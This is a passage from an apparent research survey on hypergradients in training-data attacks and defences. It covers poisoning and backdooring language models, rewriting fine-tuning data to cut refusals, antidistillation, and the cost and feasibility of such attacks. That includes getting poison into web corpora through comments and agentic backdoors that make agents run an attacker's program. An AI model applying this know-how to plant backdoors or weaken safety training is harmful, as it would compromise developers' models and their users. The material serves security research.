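*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language-model training data. As Driss and colleagues describe it, DataRater learns a function that weights examples, using hypergradients that cover only a few training steps. That is far fewer than in the reward-model experiments, where a segment typically covers 5 to 10 per cent of a run.

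*BLADE*, mostly by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses a penalty method instead. It trains one copy of the model on the selected text, and a second copy, starting from the same parameters, briefly on validation data as well. The derivative of the training loss with respect to a token's weight is the loss on that token, so the estimated hypergradient is the difference between the two copies' losses. A token is worth keeping if the copy trained on validation data predicts it much better than the other copy does. In the main experiments, BLADE keeps the best 60 per cent of tokens in each batch and resets the second copy to the first copy's parameters every 1,000 steps.

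The largest gains were in mathematics. Researchers continued training two existing language models on mathematical web text and averaged their accuracy over nine tests.

| Training data | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.4% | 31.4% |
| All 5 billion tokens | 16.7% | 33.8% |
| 3 billion tokens, chosen by RHO-1 | 25.7% | 41.1% |
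| 3 billion tokens, chosen by BLADE | 29.7% | 43.8% |

RHO-1 uses the same kind of score but trains its second copy only once, in advance. It achieved more than two thirds of BLADE's gain over training on all the text, and the rest came from keeping the two copies close together. For the smaller model, BLADE took 494 minutes, compared with 315 for training on all the text. When the goal was general ability instead of mathematics, BLADE's advantage was much smaller, with an average of 51.7 per cent compared with 49.9 per cent for training on all the text.

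The BLADE experiments did not include planted text. A selection method might discard poisoned text because that text does not help with the validation data. But a backdoor could be in text that is otherwise useful, and a validation set without the trigger would not lead the method to remove it.

### Tuning a model while someone attacks it

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, whose defender retunes the regularization penalty during the attack, also show that fixing it in advance is risky. A high value lowers accuracy when there is no attack, and a low value leaves the model fragile when there is one. Learning the penalty from a small trusted dataset avoids this choice.

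In deep networks, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the attack could affect the later layers more strongly, and that a separate penalty for each layer could therefore reduce the damage. Grid search is impractical for that many penalties, so this defence depends on hypergradients, whereas a single penalty can be tuned without them. They also found that in models that use regularization to choose which input features to rely on, regularization stabilizes that choice. An earlier study with a fixed penalty had concluded that an attacker could completely control it.

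The defence relies on trusted validation data, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume is clean and representative. They acknowledge that poor validation data would limit the model's performance, but consider it fairly common for an organization to have a few data sources it can trust. That is plausible for industrial sensors, but clean, representative data is harder to get for a model that has to do well on all kinds of web text.

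### Removing backdoors and auditing privacy

Hypergradients can also help after an attack has succeeded. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, start with a model that may contain a backdoor and a small set of clean examples. Since the defender does not know the trigger, they look for a single change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss when they add it to every clean input, and adjust the model to resist it:

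$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i+\delta,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

Here $c$ limits the size of the change. The most harmful $\delta$ depends on the parameters $\theta$, and the implicit hypergradient accounts for this. The method could work with as few as 100 clean examples.

This defence is a bilevel problem, but a much easier one than poisoning, because its inner variable is a single input-sized perturbation rather than a whole trained model. The defender already has the model and doesn't need to differentiate through its training. Progress in differentiating through long training runs therefore matters less for this defence than for the attacks it counters.

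Privacy auditing is closer to poisoning. Some developers train models with a method that provably limits how much any one example can affect the result. To check this guarantee, an auditor prepares special examples called canaries, adds a random selection of them to the training data, and then tries to tell from the finished model which ones it was trained on. The more often the auditor guesses correctly, the more the model must be revealing about its training data.

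Ordinary examples make weak canaries because they have little detectable effect on the trained model. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses hypergradients to make canaries easier to detect. In some cases, this more than doubled the amount of leakage that an audit of an image classifier could prove. Canaries optimized on a small model trained without privacy protection also worked on larger models trained with it.

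Optimized canaries are, technically, poisoned examples. Someone outside the model's ordinary data supply designs them to have a measurable effect on the trained model and inserts them in small numbers. Unlike an attacker, the auditor has the developer's consent and wants the effect to be detectable but harmless. But an advance that improves audits would also help an attacker plant examples with a lasting effect.

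### Unequal gains

In some of these experiments, better solvers improved on the best earlier methods more when used to harm than when used to help. The poison of Engstrom and colleagues did about 17 times as much damage as Gradient Cancelling, while their data selection nearly doubled the previous gain on DataComp. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, KFAC roughly doubled the damage from poisoning but increased the benefit of reweighting imbalanced classes by less than a third. In label cleaning, however, better curvature approximations often helped as much as they did in poisoning.

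These ratios partly reflect how good the alternatives were. Builders already had grid search, filters and other practical methods, so a better hypergradient added less. Attackers had no simple method that worked for indiscriminate poisoning of a deep network, and an improvement on a 0.8-point drop looks large in relative terms. Where attackers had a simple method, as with unlearnable data, the better solver helped little.

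Builders can also use their gains much more easily than poisoners can, because builders control the final training run. The poisoners in both papers knew the victim's data and training method, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Defenders have to supply a trusted target set, but they can choose and protect it themselves.

It remains unclear how attackers and defenders would fare against each other with current solvers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the two respond to each other, but only with approximate hypergradients and with regularization as the defence. Driss and colleagues tested their weights against bots, and Liao and colleagues tested theirs against noisy labels, but neither group used poison made with exact hypergradients, such as the 1,000 images that lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 13.9 points.

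## Optimizing text for language models

Text is harder to optimize with gradients than images are, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. Automatic differentiation gives the gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step away from the embedding of "cat" leads to a point that belongs to no token and so can't be written in a document. The nearest other token may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect of switching to it. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about $10^{1201}$ possible passages of 256 tokens.

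One way around this is to let each position in a passage hold a mixture, such as 70 per cent "cat" and 30 per cent "dog", and adjust the percentages by gradient descent. The optimizer must then turn the mixtures back into words, which can undo much of its progress. Suppose the second label in the ridge example had to be either 0 or 3, and someone wanted the trained parameter to be 0.6. A mixture with 47 per cent of its weight on 3 acts as a label of 1.4 and gives 0.6, but a label of 0 gives 0.25 and a label of 3 gives 1. Rounding fractional example weights to whole numbers caused the same problem in data selection.

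### A secret that never appears in the text

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, use mixtures to help the owner of a text collection find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and wants the model to connect them. Adding the secret itself to the collection would be the most effective method, but a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. The owner therefore adds other passages, whose training gradient points in the same direction as the secret's would:

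$$\max_{\pi}\ \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\ \nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(\pi)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the secret prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ contains the mixture at every position of the passage, and $\theta$ are the parameters of a proxy model trained on clean text. This is the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used on images. During the optimization, the proxy receives an average of token embeddings, weighted by the mixture. At the end, the owner draws a token from the mixture at each position.

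Bouaziz and colleagues then trained new models on the poisoned collection, starting from different random parameters. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, of which fewer than 500,000 (0.005 per cent) were poison. To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely predictions, for example its top 20. For a model trained without the collection, the probability that a given token is in the top 20 would be 20/49,136, and the probability that all five tokens of a response are would be about $10^{-17}$. For the largest model, with four secrets, the probability of scoring as well by chance was about $10^{-55}$. The poison had no noticeable effect on ordinary benchmarks.

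That tiny probability measures how sure the owner can be, not how much control the poison gives over the model, because a response token counts even if the model ranks it twentieth.

The poison does more than place words from the prompt near words from the response. On a model with 360 million parameters, passages that did only this gave a chance probability of $10^{-4}$ at best, compared with $10^{-14}$ for passages with matched gradients. The proxy can differ in size from the final model, and a larger one helps. For a final model with 135 million parameters, the chance probability was about $10^{-3}$ with a proxy of the same size and $3\times10^{-11}$ with a proxy of 1.4 billion parameters. But all these models had the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and very similar designs and training data. Bouaziz and colleagues do not know whether the poison would work with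 a different tokenizer.

The passages are also incoherent. A standard text-quality classifier marked all of them as low quality, so a developer who filters training text would probably remove them. The experiments ended with pre-training and did not test whether the secret would survive fine-tuning.

### Editing existing documents

An attacker could also make small changes to documents that are already in the training set. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, plan such edits with influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect from the finished model. If an edit changes the content $x$ of one of $n$ training examples by $\delta$, the attacker's score changes by about

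$$\Delta\varphi \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\delta^{\top}\,\nabla_x\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(x,\theta)^{\top} v\big]$$

where $v$ is the inverse-Hessian-vector product. This is the implicit hypergradient with the content of one example as the outer variable. Rosser and colleagues compute $v$ with a refined version of KFAC.

They first tested the method on images, where small edits are possible. From 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they picked 100 by their influence scores and slightly changed the pixels, trying to make a small network assign a chosen category to one test image. They did this for 200 test images and all ten categories. The probability of the chosen category rose in all 2,000 experiments. In 200 of them, the chosen category was already the network's top prediction. The edits made it the top prediction in 547 of the other 1,800, or 30 per cent, which raised the overall share from 10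 to 37 per cent.

Rosser and colleagues started from the parameters at the end of the ninth of ten epochs, so the network was trained on the edited images only in the last epoch. When they restarted from earlier epochs, the effect generally shrank. An influence function describes small movements around a finished model, so its estimates become less reliable the more the model retrains. In contrast, the poisons of Geiping and colleagues work on networks trained from scratch.

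The edits transferred only weakly between a residual network and a simpler convolutional one, though transfer was stronger from the simpler network to the residual one than in the other direction. The published comparison shows only the best result from three test images for each pair of true and target categories, so typical transfer is probably weaker than shown.

The effects on language models were much smaller. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on about two million simple children's stories. They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories in its last 1,000 training steps to make the model predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They used mixtures of tokens, as in *Winter Soldier*, and replaced about 19 tokens per story. The probability of the chosen animal rose more than that of other animals, but it became the top prediction in only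 0.1 per cent of the relevant positions. The edits also garbled some sentences.

A test on simple ciphers, in which the model has to shift every letter by a given number of places in the alphabet, suggests one reason for the small effect. Edits mostly raised the probability of wrong shifts that the model already rated as fairly likely. They could not overcome its confidence in the right shift, even though the attacker could change the embeddings directly, which is impossible with real text. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pre-training or later training stages.

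### Choosing where to edit and what to write

Influence scores may be more useful for choosing which examples to change than for choosing the new words. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, note that *Infusion* changed behaviour reliably only for images, and that its effect faded with longer training. They use influence scores to pick training examples, then replace the answers with ready-made sentences instead of using gradients to write new ones.

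They fine-tuned four language models on 64,000 examples and tried to make the models decline more often when a question has no reliable answer. They ranked the examples by estimated influence on this behaviour and changed 1,600 (2.5 per cent). Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with statements such as "I cannot provide a useful response" worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

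| Model | No rewriting | Random examples rewritten | Examples ranked as most helpful rewritten | Examples ranked as most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also declined some questions they should have answered. Choosing examples with a ranking computed on the smallest model generally worked better for the other three models than choosing them at random, so a compute-intensive influence calculation on a large model may be unnecessary.

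The same method could weaken safety training. When Luo and colleagues replaced answers with statements of willingness to comply, the largest model's score on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, fell from 0.84 to 0.42. Rewriting random examples instead lowered it to 0.63. On another test of harmful requests, random examples did almost as much damage as selected ones, so someone who can rewrite 1,600 fine-tuning answers may not need influence scores. The rewritten answers also state the intended behaviour openly, so someone reading the data could notice them.

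Deletion and extra weight worked poorly for Luo and colleagues, but their results do not show that exact hypergradients would have failed. MAGIC computed exact hypergradients and predicted the effect of removing fine-tuning examples almost perfectly. Luo and colleagues approximated the curvature, changed more of the data, and measured behaviour instead of loss.

### Rewarding a text generator

Hypergradients can also train a second language model to write the data. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues give this generator Wikipedia articles to paraphrase and train a target model on the results. They compute the hypergradient for the weight of each paraphrase with the method of Engstrom and colleagues, and use it as that paraphrase's reward:

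$$r(x_i) = \frac{\partial \varphi(A(w))}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}, \qquad \text{update to } \psi\ \propto\ \sum_i r(x_i)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(x_i)$$

Here a higher score $\varphi$ is better. The generator has parameters $\psi$ and writes text $x_i$ with probability $\pi_\psi(x_i)$. The update makes the generator more likely to write texts like those with high rewards. No derivative has to pass through the words, because the generator has already sampled them and the update changes only their probability.

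One could instead train the target model on a whole dataset, measure the score, and give every text the same reward, but this signal is very weak when the dataset contains tens of thousands of texts. Thrush and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their separate rewards for each text lead, on average, to nearly the same update as optimizing the whole dataset's score. This is because writing a kind of text slightly more often has the same average effect on the training gradient as giving it slightly more weight, and only the random variation between batches differs. The resulting error is small when batches are large and the learning rate is small relative to the number of steps. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a convex training loss, but neither condition held in the successful experiments.

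In one experiment, the score measured how closely the changes to 441 of GPT-2's weights matched a 21-by-21 QR code. Each weight stood for one square, whose colour depended on whether the weight increased or decreased during training. In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases, GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps of 1,024 texts each, and the hypergradient calculation went back through all 96 steps. By the end, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a code that a phone could scan. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its computing requirements, and they did not test the generator separately on new articles.

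A smaller version, with a picture of the number 67 in 42 weights, allowed more comparisons. Rewards based on 96 steps produced the only perfect picture, although this took a second attempt with different articles. The pictures produced with rewards based on one or eight steps each had at least one wrong square.

The paraphrases for the number 67 remained mostly readable, with an occasional stray word. But when the goal was to shrink a whole weight matrix, the generator produced gibberish. Training did not penalize drift from normal language, so whether the text looked ordinary depended on the goal.

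These experiments worked when the hypergradient calculation went through Adam, and mostly failed when it went through plain gradient descent. The failures were not just a mismatch with the final training, because the tests of those generators normally used plain gradient descent as well. Thrush and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but Adam's formula suggests one. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the reward is the dot product of the text's gradient and the score's gradient, so parameters with large gradients dominate it. Adam's first step moves parameter $j$ by $-\eta g_j/\sqrt{g_j^2+\epsilon}$, where $g_j$ is the gradient from the whole batch and $\epsilon$ is the constant inside the root. If text $i$ contributes $g_{ij}$ to that gradient, the derivative of the step with respect to the text's weight is

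$$-\eta\,g_{ij}\,\frac{\epsilon}{(g_j^2+\epsilon)^{3/2}}$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the fraction is about 350 when $g_j$ is 0.001 but a millionth when $g_j$ is 1. The reward therefore depends mainly on parameters with $g_j$ near zero, where a single text can still change which way the parameter moves. The QR code depends only on which way each weight moves, so this is probably important there. SAMA's correction for Adam likewise made a large difference when learning example weights.

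Plain gradient descent was useful in at least one test, where the score measured how well a Llama model with about a billion parameters predicted text in another language, although the articles and instructions were all in English. The generator learned to write in the right language with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, yet further training on either generator's text improved the Llama model. Its perplexity on Spanish text fell from 204 to 31 with the Adam-based generator and to 54 with the other. Training on real Spanish passages lowered it to 18.

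The generator had one advantage that few attackers would have, as the table shows.

| | Matched gradients | Edited stories | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Connect a secret prompt and response | Replace one predicted animal with another | Write a QR code into the weights |
| Text under the optimizer's control | Under 0.005% of all tokens | 100 of 64,000 stories | All of it |
| Model and training | Up to 1.4 billion parameters, from scratch | 8 million parameters, last 1,000 steps | GPT-2, 96 further steps |
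| Result | Detectable with near certainty | Top prediction rarely changed | Scannable code |

Thrush and colleagues warn that similar methods could produce subtle poison. They did not test how much of the effect would remain if the paraphrases were a small part of a larger training set.

### Making a model's outputs harder to learn from

A company that sells access to a language model may want to prevent competitors from training a cheaper copy on its answers. This is network distillation, not dataset distillation. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced, changes how the original model, the teacher, chooses its words. The aim is to keep its answers useful to readers but make them bad training data for the copy, the student. The method adds a term to the teacher's usual score for each possible next token $a$:

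$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(a) + \lambda\,\nabla\ell(\theta_P)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a;\theta_P)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $\tau$ controls how random its sampling is, and $\ell$ is the loss of a proxy student with parameters $\theta_P$ on some task. The added term is a one-step hypergradient that estimates how much the proxy's loss would rise after one training step on token $a$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The method works on discrete text because the teacher generates one token at a time, so every token in the vocabulary can be scored. To avoid computing a separate gradient for each token, the method compares the proxy with a copy that is slightly worse at the task, and favours tokens to which the worse copy assigns higher probability.

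The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families. Training on the altered answers of a 7-billion-parameter teacher could leave a student worse at mathematics than before, while the teacher still solved 70 per cent of the problems. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20 per cent.

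But accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the answers remain. At about 71 per cent accuracy, one published answer begins with a string of unrelated words and a refusal to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. At 82 per cent, another is readable apart from a few odd phrases. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* describes the same conflict, in which unnatural reasoning is harder to imitate but also less useful to legitimate users.

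 That 2026 paper therefore looks for a defence that keeps the reasoning fluent.

Visible damage also helps the people making the copy, because they can discard the worst answers. Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore limits how detectable the changes may be, much as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did for poisoned sensor data. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), removing visibly broken answers raised the student's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A student that adapted its training to the defence did better still, beating an ordinary student by 11.9 points at one setting. Later training can also undo the protection. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that most of the harm to the student disappeared after reinforcement learning at low and moderate defence strengths.

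Rewriting whole answers may protect a model better than changing single tokens. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), gradient-guided swaps of 30 tokens had little effect on student models, possibly because 30 was too few. Optimized rewriting of the full reasoning lowered the students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing.

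## Would scalable hypergradients help attackers against foundation models?

In the laboratory, better hypergradients have made poison far more damaging. But the victims were small, and the attackers knew their data and training methods. For the same progress to help someone attack a foundation model, five premises have to hold:

1. Attackers can afford to compute the hypergradients.
2. The victim's training responds smoothly enough to changes in its data.
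3. Poison made on a proxy model works on a victim whose architecture, data order and later training the attacker does not know.
4. Optimized data gets into the training corpus and stays there.
5. Optimized poison works better than poison that anyone could write by hand.

How well they hold depends on the attacker. An outsider can only put text on the web and hope a developer collects it. A supplier, such as a data contractor, provides part of the fine-tuning data. An insider works for the developer and can see the real training run, so does not need a proxy. The attacker's goal also matters, because planting one hidden behaviour is a very different task from making a model worse at everything.

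### What the gradients would cost

No published study seems to estimate the cost of such an attack, so the estimate below is new and rough. It starts from the CIFAR-10 attack of Engstrom and colleagues, which took about 800 outer steps. At four passes through training per hypergradient, the attack would take the equivalent of about 3,200 training runs. The table assumes six operations per parameter per token, 400 trillion operations per second on each H100 GPU, and a price of 2 US dollars per GPU-hour.

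| What the attacker differentiates through | One run, GPU-hours | 3,200 runs, GPU-hours | Cost of 3,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 0.33 | 1,100 | $2,100 |
| Pre-training 1.3 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens | 280 | 900,000 | $1.8 million |
| Pre-training 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens | 1,700 | 5.3 million | $11 million |
| Pre-training 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens | 14,000 | 45 million | $90 million |

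One row can be checked against a real run by Graf and colleagues, who pre-trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four H100 nodes, or about 288 GPU-hours if each node has the usual eight GPUs. The row's estimate is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out the work of differentiating each step and assumes fast 16-bit arithmetic, which Engstrom and colleagues' implementation cannot use.

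Time is as much of an obstacle as money, because the outer steps have to run one after another. Repeating that nine-hour run 3,200 times on the same machines would take more than three years. Today's leading models are much larger than any in the table, so nobody is going to optimize poison for them by differentiating through all of pre-training 800 times.

The number of steps is the weakest part of the estimate, since it comes from a single attack on an image classifier, and nobody knows how many steps a good poison for a language model would take. Engstrom and colleagues needed only a few steps to improve on earlier data selection methods, and 50 to tune a learning-rate schedule. If the attack on the 13-billion-parameter model took 50 steps, it would cost about $5.6 million, which a government could easily pay.

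Better algorithms for computing the derivative can help only to a limited extent. An exact method that retrains the model at every outer step needs at least one run per step, so the 3,200 runs could fall to 800 at best. Larger savings have to come from fewer outer steps, shorter segments of training or smaller models. Engstrom and colleagues suggest small proxy models. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* had already run into the limit, using GPT-2 to differentiate through many training steps and only a single step for larger models.

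Fine-tuning is different because almost anyone can afford about $2,000, and small groups already compute exact hypergradients for short runs. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) did so for a billion-parameter language model, using an open-source library. One of them is an independent researcher and the other two belong to animal advocacy groups. Their run had only about 59 steps, but a supplier's poison may not need to last much longer.

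### Whether training responds smoothly

Exact hypergradients are useless when training is not metasmooth. Attackers cannot control how a victim trains its model, but they compute the hypergradient on their own proxy model, which they can train in a metasmooth way. Engstrom and colleagues made poison using a metasmooth classifier, and it did about three quarters as much damage to a standard classifier as to the metasmooth one, so the victim's standard training weakened the attack but did not stop it.

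For fine-tuning, the evidence is good but narrow. Brazilek and colleagues used hypergradients to predict how their model's loss would change when they left out parts of the training data. In each of ten runs, the predictions ranked five retrained models in the correct order. This would happen by chance once in 120 tries, so ten in a row is convincing. But they trained only a small set of added parameters for a few steps, so training had little opportunity to become chaotic. When Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a peak learning rate much higher or lower than the one they chose made training rough. A supplier would often not know which rate the customer uses.

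There is even less evidence on pre-training. Engstrom and colleagues measured metasmoothness mainly on small image classifiers, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for the full pre-training of a large language model. An attacker could avoid the problem by differentiating through a short, smooth segment late in training, but the poison would then be optimized for that segment, and the attacker cannot control when the victim trains on it.

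### From a proxy to an unknown victim

Developers routinely use small proxy models to choose training data for large ones, which assumes that data affects both in related ways. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that the influence of training data is consistent across scale. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) used small fine-tuning runs to learn which sets of poisoned examples work best, and the results carried over to full-scale fine-tuning. The secret prompts of Bouaziz and colleagues also worked when the proxy and the final model differed in size.

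Differences in training recipe may be harder for an attacker to handle than differences in size, though. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites work in which proxy-based data selection broke down once other training parameters changed. It also describes developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute, but they controlled the training recipe at both scales. The paper argues that experiments on proxies alone cannot establish whether a result will hold at a larger scale or under another recipe, so someone has to run the larger experiment. A developer can do that, but an outside attacker has to wait until the victim releases its model, perhaps a year later, when the attacker can no longer change the poison.

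Poison in pre-training data also has to survive later training, and two recent studies of this had opposite results. Graf and colleagues planted statements that favoured one company over a competitor, such as one car maker over another, at 0.1 per cent of all tokens. After pre-training, models of every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters had shifted towards the favoured company by 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean instruction tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

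In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models retained more of the backdoor. They pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 per cent poison, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run the attacker's program when the trigger appears. In one version, the trigger is a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. In the other, it is ordinary text that occurs naturally in the intended victim's work. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the final agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts.

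| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

One success in 32 is a lenient measure, but reasonable for an agent that many people use all day. Graf and colleagues instead measured an average preference on questions without a trigger, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other. Clean post-training could plausibly weaken a general opinion more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the post-training data, but neither study tested this.

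Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture, tokenizer or post-training, which is about as hard as the transfer problem gets. Their attack still worked, but it didn't use gradients. They had a commercial language model write the poison on many topics and in many styles, so that the victim would learn the association in general and not just in one setting. Optimizing with hypergradients doesn't favor edits that generalize in this way. It finds any edits that change the proxy's behavior, including ones that work only because of the proxy's particular parameters. The edits that Rosser and colleagues optimized transferred only weakly between two kinds of image network.

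Averaging over many proxies helps with this, as MetaPoison showed for images, but it multiplies the cost. With 24 proxies, even the fine-tuning attack in the table would go from about $2,000 to $50,000. An outsider would also want the proxies to include the later stages of training.

### Getting into the corpus and staying there

Graf and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much text an outsider can place in a training corpus. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into it. They consider this feasible with automated posting, though they simulated the comments and tested the posting only on private copies of common website software. Advertisements also put a stranger's text on many pages, but standard crawlers don't record it, so they conclude that an attack through advertisements would fail.

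These figures come from one public data pipeline. The leading AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, and outsiders cannot measure their inclusion rates. Developers who publish their pipelines are easier to study and therefore easier to target. Groups that train models in smaller languages are also more exposed, because they have less clean text to outnumber the poison.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, and text optimized with hypergradients would probably survive this less well than ordinary text. When Graf and colleagues tested several kinds of poison, rephrasing removed the unnatural ones, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of the false or slanted claims in plain language kept their meaning. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a deliberate defence against poisoning.

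Gradient-optimized text is vulnerable here because its effect depends on exact wording, which rewriting changes, whereas a plain claim only needs its meaning to survive. The optimized text also often looks odd, as the passages of Bouaziz and colleagues did.

The best argument that hypergradients would help attackers is that optimized text need not be gibberish, as some of the paraphrases in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* showed. But those experiments did not include filtering or rewriting. Until someone tests such text as a small part of a realistic corpus, an outside attacker has more reason to rely on plain prose than on optimized text.

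A supplier has less to worry about, because the customer has already agreed to take the data. The customer may still check it, and can inspect a few thousand examples much more closely than the whole web.

Developers and website owners could make the outsider's task harder without knowing anything about the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments, or filter them separately from the page they appear on. They found WordPress on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to WordPress, such as requiring people to log in before they post, could stop outsiders from poisoning many of these pages through comments.

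### Whether optimization beats simple poison

#### Planting one behaviour

Souly and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that attackers do not need hypergradients. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. They also trained some models with larger or smaller amounts of clean data, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

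They then compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means the text has noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but 100 documents were not enough. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

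No one optimized any of this poison. If hypergradients could reduce the number of poisoned documents needed from 250 to 100, the outsider in Graf and colleagues' scenario would have to comment on about 77,000 pages instead of 190,000. That saves work, but someone who can automate comments on 77,000 pages can also automate them on 190,000.

However, producing nonsense on command is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives post-training. They also found that further clean training slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switches the model from English to German. Hu and colleagues did test survival, but their main experiments used 100 million tokens of poison, or about 60,000 documents of the average length Souly and colleagues used. An outsider would need some 46 million comments to supply that much. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried,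 equivalent to about 300 such documents, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. A better poison could help an attacker a lot somewhere between 300 and 60,000 documents.

Hu and colleagues found one such improvement by thinking about what a model learns from different kinds of documents. One of the two designs they wrote by hand was considerably more effective than the other in most settings. This suggests that there are still improvements to find with methods that take less compute than gradients, though gradients could bring further gains.

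*Pick Your Poison* makes the best case for optimization. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to respond to a trigger, always using the same number of poisoned examples from the same pool. The attack succeeded between 3 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on which examples they picked. Studies that pick poisoned examples at random can therefore badly underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

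The SAILS algorithm, which learns from trial and error, chose examples much better than the obvious method of scoring each one with an influence function and keeping the best. SAILS fine-tunes the model on a few hundred sets of examples, trains a small language model to predict a set's success from its text, uses that model to rank millions of other sets, and tests only the most promising. It beat the best influence scores by an average of 30 percentage points. It needs no access to the victim's parameters, and it worked on a commercial model that could be fine-tuned only through the provider's interface.

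The reason for the difference bears directly on hypergradients. When a set contains just two examples, its success rate is the rate without them, plus the separate effect of each, plus an interaction between them:

$$R_{12} = R_0 + e_1 + e_2 + u_{12}$$

Larger sets have an interaction for every pair and every larger group. Influence scores estimate only the separate effects. Suppose two examples each raise the success rate by 10 points, but together raise it by only 12 because they teach the model the same thing. Then $u_{12}$ is $-8$, but adding up the scores would predict an increase of 20. Muhamed and colleagues point out that better influence estimates (they cite MAGIC) make the separate effects more accurate but still don't capture the interactions. They also found that optimizing such a score too hard can lower the real success rate.

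An attacker could get around this by changing a few examples at a time and computing a new hypergradient after each change, since each new one would reflect what is already in the set. At four runs per hypergradient, 400 fine-tuning runs would be enough for 100 such steps. It is an open question whether this would beat SAILS, but testing it would take fairly little compute. Andrew Ilyas, who helped develop REPLAY and MAGIC, wrote *Pick Your Poison* with four other researchers.

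#### Influence without deception

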